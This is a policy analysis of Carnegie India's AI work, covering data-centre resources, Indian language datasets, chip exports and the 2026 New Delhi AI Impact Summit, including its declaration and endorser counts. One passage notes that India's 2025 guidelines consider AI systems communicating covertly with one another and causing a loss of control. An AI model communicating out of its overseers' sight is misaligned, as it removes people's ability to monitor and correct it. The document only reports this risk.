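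The error need not undermine his argument, which depends more on where the water comes from than on the national total. Even on the higher estimate, data centres would use far less water than Indian farms. But most of India's data centres are in Mumbai, Hyderabad, Delhi, Bengaluru and Chennai, where water is already scarce, and a large one could compete with households for it. A sensible first condition would be that operators measure and publish how much water they use and where they get it.

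Ranjan expects data centres' share of India's electricity use to rise from under 1 percent to about 3 percent by 2030. Some will need their own high-voltage substations, which other customers could end up paying for through their bills. India's grid also loses 16.64 percent of the electricity it carries, at least double the global average, and data centre operators already run diesel generators when the supply fails.

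### Why more language data is not enough

Even with enough computing power, an AI model may not work well for speakers of India's less digitised languages. The usual remedy is to train it on more text and speech in those languages. Charukeshi Bhatt, a research analyst, argues in the same collection that this starts too late, because a dataset results from earlier choices about whose speech to record, who digitises it and who checks it.

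Government documents and laws, for example, are easy to collect, but few people talk the way they are written. Bhatt cites research in Africa in which native speakers found digitised versions of their languages alien because so much of the material came from formal sources. A farmer who asks about a crop disease may use a local name that a dataset built from such sources does not contain. The model's answer can still be fluent, and the farmer may be unable to tell that it does not match the question.

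Bhatt therefore wants local language centres, where speakers would work with teachers and specialists to record everyday usage, idioms and oral knowledge. She argues that contributors should get regular pay because the work is skilled. She cites two existing efforts: Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology programme, to which people can donate speech and text, and Masakhane, a network of researchers and native speakers who build language tools in Africa. She also wants AI companies to help fund this work, since it would improve their products.

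The advice is sensible, but Bhatt offers little evidence of how much difference it would make. She compares language models with image generators, which often fail to reproduce a picture exactly, and attributes this failure to patterns in their training data. Image generators can also fail because they create new pictures instead of copying old ones. A better test would compare how well a model trained on community recordings and one trained on a larger collection of online text answer questions from farmers or patients.

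### Chips, TRUST and DPI abroad

India still relies on the United States for advanced chips, however much it invests at home. In February 2025, Donald Trump and Narendra Modi announced the TRUST initiative (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology), under which the two governments planned to speed up the construction of American AI infrastructure in India. Carnegie India hosted closed talks on the same subject that April.

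Chaudhuri, then the centre's director, discussed American limits on chip exports at the GTS Innovation Dialogue on 11 December 2025. According to The Tribune's *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* (2025), he said India had been dissatisfied with its classification under the Biden administration's "diffusion rule", which left it outside the group of close allies that faced no cap. The Trump administration was considering a replacement, and Chaudhuri was cautiously optimistic about it.

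He argued for a more lenient system on the grounds that India would become a major centre for data storage and computing, as new investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google suggested. All three companies fund Carnegie India's work or its conference, and they would benefit from easier exports to their Indian data centres. India would need the chips whoever built the data centres, so the argument does not depend on the companies' funding. But it relies on Washington seeing their investments as a reason to be lenient. Bhandari's strategy is meant to give India something to bargain with if Washington is not lenient.

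Mohanty and Sahu thought India's success with DPI at home would make its approach to AI attractive to other developing countries, and the 2025 guidelines make a similar case. India can export its methods for delivering AI services more easily than it can help others get the computing power to run them, because other countries can copy an open payments standard without taking anything away from India, but two countries can't use the same chip at the same time.

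### Present uses and frontier risks

Mohanty and Sahu also expected India's light regulation to appeal to developing countries that did not want the rich world's "obsession with 'existential risk'" to hold them back. Chaudhuri made a similar argument in December 2025. According to The Tribune, he said discussions in the United States and China often focused on superintelligence, while India cared about what AI could do now for farmers, patients and students. He cited 16 million Indian farmers who receive AI advice about their crops in 19 or 20 languages. He did not oppose all regulation, but thought the government did not want to regulate AI while it was developing so quickly.

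These priorities are reasonable. Indian officials cannot control how American or Chinese companies train their models, and delaying a useful medical or farming service harms the people who would use it. Mohanty and Sahu cite researchers who consider missing out on AI's benefits a risk in itself for developing countries.

A country can be harmed by frontier AI without building any. Bhandari's essay in Singh and colleagues begins with a warning from scholars at the Carnegie Endowment that India could suffer AI's harms while getting few of its benefits, and could face adversaries who use frontier models against it. For example, an attacker could use such a model to break into an Indian hospital's computers even if the hospital uses no AI.

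Wide adoption adds other dangers. If the services that advise millions of farmers rely on the same foreign model, one fault could lead to bad advice across several states in the same season. Mohanty and Sahu had already warned that dependence on a few AI systems in finance, health or security could have catastrophic effects. The 2025 guidelines also consider AI systems that communicate covertly with one another and cause a "disruptive loss of control".

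India can keep Chaudhuri's priorities and still prepare for these risks. It could test foreign models before ministries use them, keep a second supplier for essential services and improve its defences against cyberattacks. It can do this without building a frontier model or slowing down services that already work. The guidelines recommend some of these protections, including human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure. They also proposed an expert committee, to which MeitY has appointed Ravindran, according to Tech Observer. But the guidelines have no legal force of their own, so most of these protections depend on what ministries, regulators and companies choose to do.

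## What did Carnegie India do for the 2026 AI Impact Summit?

Carnegie India did most of its work for the AI Impact Summit before the summit opened. It held an official preparatory conference in December 2025 and was an outside "knowledge partner" to one of the summit's seven working groups. That group set up the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of AI projects that other countries can copy, and the centre contributed to it. In April 2026 the centre's scholars published a mostly favourable assessment of the summit.

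The New Delhi summit was the fourth in a series. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, governments discussed the dangers of the most advanced AI models, and several later set up AI safety institutes. In Seoul in May 2024, they called for closer cooperation between these institutes, and sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments. The Paris summit of February 2025, which India co-chaired, gave more attention to sustainability and the public interest. India focused its own summit, in February 2026, on what AI could do for development. The summit's working groups covered skills, social inclusion, safe and trusted AI, resilience and energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good. India co-chaired each one with other countries.

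### Preparing for the summit

The preparatory conference was the second GTS Innovation Dialogue, which Carnegie India and the MEA held in New Delhi. Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025* (2025) describes it as an official pre-summit event and gives the date as 11 December, the day of the public sessions, though closed discussions began the day before. More than 200 people took part in the closed discussions and over 1,200 attended the public sessions, in person or online, according to Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* (2025). The organisers hoped the working groups would use some of the ideas in their first drafts.

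Two of the officials responsible for those drafts spoke on the opening public panel. Debjani Ghosh, of the government think tank NITI Aayog, was the Indian co-chair of the group on economic growth and social good. Saurabh Garg, the most senior civil servant in the statistics ministry, led the group on access to AI resources. Ghosh said that earlier summits had focused on safety, control and action, while India wanted to discuss impact and tangible benefits for citizens, according to ThePrint's *Aadhaar, UPI & beyond* (2026). About 40 countries had joined her group by then, and more than 35 had joined Garg's.

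On another panel, people who run AI services in education, farming and women's health explained why so many projects never get past the pilot stage. They blamed government systems more than the models, citing slow procurement, data that only the government holds, and too few frontline staff. Free cloud credits had paid for early experiments, but someone then had to pay the recurring costs. A ministry could like a tool that worked in a few clinics and still have no budget to expand it. The philanthropist Sunil Wadhwani, whose institute develops AI for public services, estimated that the technology is only 30 percent of the solution and that the rest is getting people to use it in their daily work.

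On 16 December the centre held a closed roundtable in Menlo Park, California, with the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), another Indian think tank, and its American affiliate, ORF America. It was meant to help shape India's approach to the summit. Rudra Chaudhuri and Amlan Mohanty, whom ORF America listed as a Carnegie India fellow, both spoke. The recommendations included guarantees that countries would keep their access to AI models when political relations changed, but the summit's declaration contains no such guarantee.

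Many other organisations helped with the preparations. ORF's *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) covers 22 pre-summit events that ORF and its partners held between August 2025 and January 2026. The government's list, on IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good Working Group* page, includes a forum run by the chip company Qualcomm and a workshop on drones for disaster management. So official pre-summit status was not much of a distinction. Carnegie India's work for Ghosh's group brought it closer to the summit's results.

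The centre's role during the summit week is less well documented. Chaudhuri had just left. Arun K. Singh, who had a leadership role until Anit Mukherjee arrived, would have been the obvious person to represent the centre, but it is unclear whether he did. Afterwards the centre made a podcast series about the summit. In an episode that the Carnegie Endowment published in May 2026, Nidhi Singh, an associate fellow at the centre, interviewed Garg about his working group.

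### How the Global AI Impact Commons works

Ghosh's group, with the Netherlands and Indonesia as the other co-chairs, wanted to help useful AI projects spread from one country to another. Carnegie India was a knowledge partner to the group and contributed to the Commons, according to a footnote to an essay by Shruti Mittal, a research analyst, and Nidhi Singh, in the collection by Singh and colleagues. The footnote has no details of what the centre wrote or which projects it added.

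The Commons is a repository of "impact stories" about AI projects that have reported measurable benefits. Each entry uses the same format, listing the project's results, partners and measures of success, then the money, staff and technology another country would need to copy it. An official choosing between two tools for diagnosing the same disease could compare what each had achieved and what it would take to run them. The speakers in December thought a pilot's survival depended on its staff and partners, both of which the entries cover.

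One entry is about Adalat AI, an Indian non-profit whose software transcribes speech in court and helps courts work without paper. India's courts had more than 50 million pending cases in 2025, according to IDR's *What does it take to embed AI in government systems*. ICTworks reported that the High Court of Kerala, a state in southern India, has ordered all the courts below it to use the software for witness testimony. Mittal and Nidhi Singh write that the Commons entry attributes the project's success to its modest need for resources and a shared common-law history. They think these make it easy to copy in African countries, where Adalat AI is running pilots.

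Mittal and Nidhi Singh call the project "a proven and scalable model", but the public evidence is weaker than that. DRK Foundation's *Adalat AI* page credits the software with shortening cases by 30 to 50 percent, which would be remarkable for a transcription tool because cases also wait for judges, lawyers and documents. DAKSH's *AI for Justice* (2026), a report on AI in India's courts, found that adoption was ad hoc and poorly documented. It found little information about the vendors in transcription and translation pilots, how they handled data or how the results were checked. DAKSH concluded that it was difficult to tell whether AI was making the courts more efficient.

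To find out, a state could introduce the software in some courts a year before others and compare how long similar cases took. The African pilots will need their own tests because, even if courts in Kenya and India follow similar procedures, the software also has to understand local languages and accents.

Mittal and Nidhi Singh argue that the Commons needs a permanent institution and stable funding to verify new submissions, update old entries and keep the categories consistent as AI changes. Without these, they warn, it could become an unreliable archive. At the December conference, the plans for the summit had included an "impact repository" and a lasting consortium to support such work. The essay's call for a permanent institution suggests that the consortium was not in place by the end of April. It is unclear whether anyone has maintained the Commons since then.

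They also want it to include projects that failed, harmed users or closed, and the lack of these is the more serious gap. If twenty courts try a tool and three publish good results, a collection of successes contains only those three, and an official reading it would overestimate the tool's chance of working. Failures would also show which conditions matter, such as good internet connections or trained clerks. But companies and ministries have little reason to submit their own failures, so the organisers would probably have to look for them or make later reporting a condition of being listed.

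The assessment is candid for one written by a contributor to the project, and the footnote discloses the connection. But its doubts are mostly about the future, and Mittal and Nidhi Singh do not examine whether the benefits in the existing entries are real. An outside reviewer would probably have checked that first.

### From "AI safety" to "secure and trusted AI"

About 600,000 people attended the summit, according to Nidhi Singh's separate essay on its results. CUTS's *The Talk* (2026) reported that crowds overwhelmed the entry system on the second day. Companies announced more than $200 billion in AI investment, though the largest pledges run for seven years or more. The main diplomatic result was a declaration, which governments adopted alongside several voluntary projects, including the Commons.

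Tejas Bharadwaj, a senior research analyst at Carnegie India, compared the declarations from the four summits in Singh and colleagues' collection. He counted how often each one refers to "AI safety".

| Summit | References to "AI safety" | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 10 countries and the EU |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
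| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | About 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |

(Bharadwaj gives nine countries for Seoul, but his list of them has ten.)

Word counts are a crude measure, but the substance changed too. At Bletchley Park, countries and companies agreed that governments should test the next generation of AI models before their release. In the New Delhi declaration's section on "secure and trusted AI", governments recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policies, but do not mention testing models before release.

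Security and safety overlap, but security is mainly about attackers, such as someone who tricks a hospital's AI model into revealing patients' records. Safety also covers harm that nobody intended, such as when a model recommends the wrong dose of a drug or operators lose control of an advanced system. Governments could deal with some of these problems under the heading of trust, but the declaration does not commit them to doing so.

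This change began outside India. Bharadwaj points out that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and that the United States replaced its safety institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. He says the debate has gradually matured, moving from existential threats to making AI reliable and useful. But the older concerns are no less serious. AI models have become much more capable since 2023, which makes testing them before release more important.

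Bharadwaj cites a proposal from the working group on safe and trusted AI as evidence that India remained committed to safety. The group wanted an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of resources for testing and deploying AI in developing countries. The declaration instead names a "Trusted AI Commons", a platform for technical tools, benchmarks and best practices. This is probably the same project, in which case the work on safety continued but governments removed the word "safety" even from its title.

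Thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the Indian company Sarvam AI, also signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymous, aggregated information about how people use their systems, so researchers and officials can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to improve testing in languages and cultures that AI developers have neglected. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, the companies can choose their own tools and methods for this.

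Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) introduced these as "a pair of safety commitments", which overstates how much they do for safety. Testing in more languages can reveal safeguards that work in English but fail in Hindi, and usage data could reveal some kinds of misuse. But neither commitment requires a company to look for dangerous abilities in a new model or to delay releasing it.

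### How many countries endorsed the declaration?

Published counts of the New Delhi Declaration's endorsers differ mainly because countries kept joining. When the summit ended, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw counted 88 endorsers, made up of 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

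The official text in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 89 names: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it is probably an early version that nobody updated.

Carnegie India's scholars count the declaration's endorsers differently. Nidhi Singh writes of "over ninety-two countries and international organizations", while Bharadwaj counts 92 countries plus the two organisations, which would make 94. He probably added the organisations to a total that already included them. If so, one more country joined after 24 February, and about 90 countries have endorsed the declaration.

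### Wide agreement on weak terms

Nidhi Singh sees the number of endorsers as evidence that a developing country can set the terms of a major international discussion about technology. Bharadwaj adds that the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, signed this time alongside China and Russia. He credits India with balancing very different approaches to AI.

In *The Big Picture*, the consultancy The Asia Group gives a simpler explanation, arguing that non-binding terms made it easier for a wide range of countries to take part. The summit text supports this. The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times, and governments mostly "take note" of the summit's projects, including the Commons, without promising money or setting a date for reporting progress. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a separate document about wider access to AI resources, is also voluntary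 but has only 25 endorsers. Some governments may have needed more time to consider it, but many apparently preferred noting the charter to endorsing it.

The Paris statement was not binding either, so weak terms are only part of the explanation. In Paris, the Trump administration had criticised European regulation. In New Delhi it still strongly opposed any global governance of AI, but the declaration there contained little for it to object to. Britain's decision is more puzzling. It had complained that the Paris statement was unclear about global governance and did too little about national security, but the New Delhi text is hardly more specific about either.

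Others had wanted more from the summit. Before it began, *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, published by the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, called for voluntary mechanisms with some accountability. The companies' commitments could have met this standard with a deadline and a public report on what each company had done. On 18 February, during the summit week, the Indian research and advocacy group IT for Change (2026) and its partners held a roundtable called "AI Governance from the South: Red Lines to Baselines". More than 40 organisations, researchers and policy specialists discussed a different approach to governing AI. The roundtable took place before the summit ended and governments adopted the declaration, so it was not a response to the final text.

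Whether the wide endorsement counts as success depends on the purpose. A project like the Commons benefits when many countries take part, and can work without binding rules as long as someone pays for its upkeep. The risks from frontier models depend more on a few developers and the governments that can regulate them. Signatures from 90 countries do little to reduce those risks if nothing requires the developers to act. The summit was therefore more successful as a meeting about using AI, which was closer to what India wanted, than as one about controlling it.

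Nidhi Singh also describes India as the steward of a "third way" between the major AI powers. Her essay does not mention that India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for semiconductor supply chains and advanced manufacturing, during the same week. Fortune described the alliance's purpose as countering China's AI efforts. India can speak for developing countries and still cooperate closely with Washington, and it needs access to American chips. But its third way is more about putting development first than about staying neutral between the United States and China.

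### Next stop: Geneva

The fifth summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from Switzerland's communications office, BAKOM, lists two priorities, which are using AI for "prosperity and progress for all" and ensuring that AI is used in a trustworthy, responsible and safe way. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Swissinfo reported that the United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028.

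Nidhi Singh predicted that India's emphasis on development would be hard to reverse in Geneva. The first Swiss priority fits her prediction, while the second brings safety back onto the agenda. Bharadwaj hopes Switzerland will also start talks on an international institution for auditing AI models, similar to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together. Developing countries and start-ups could then use tests that only large companies and government institutes can now afford. The Swiss government has chosen Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of CERN, to lead its work on the summit, but this does not mean it plans to create such an institution.
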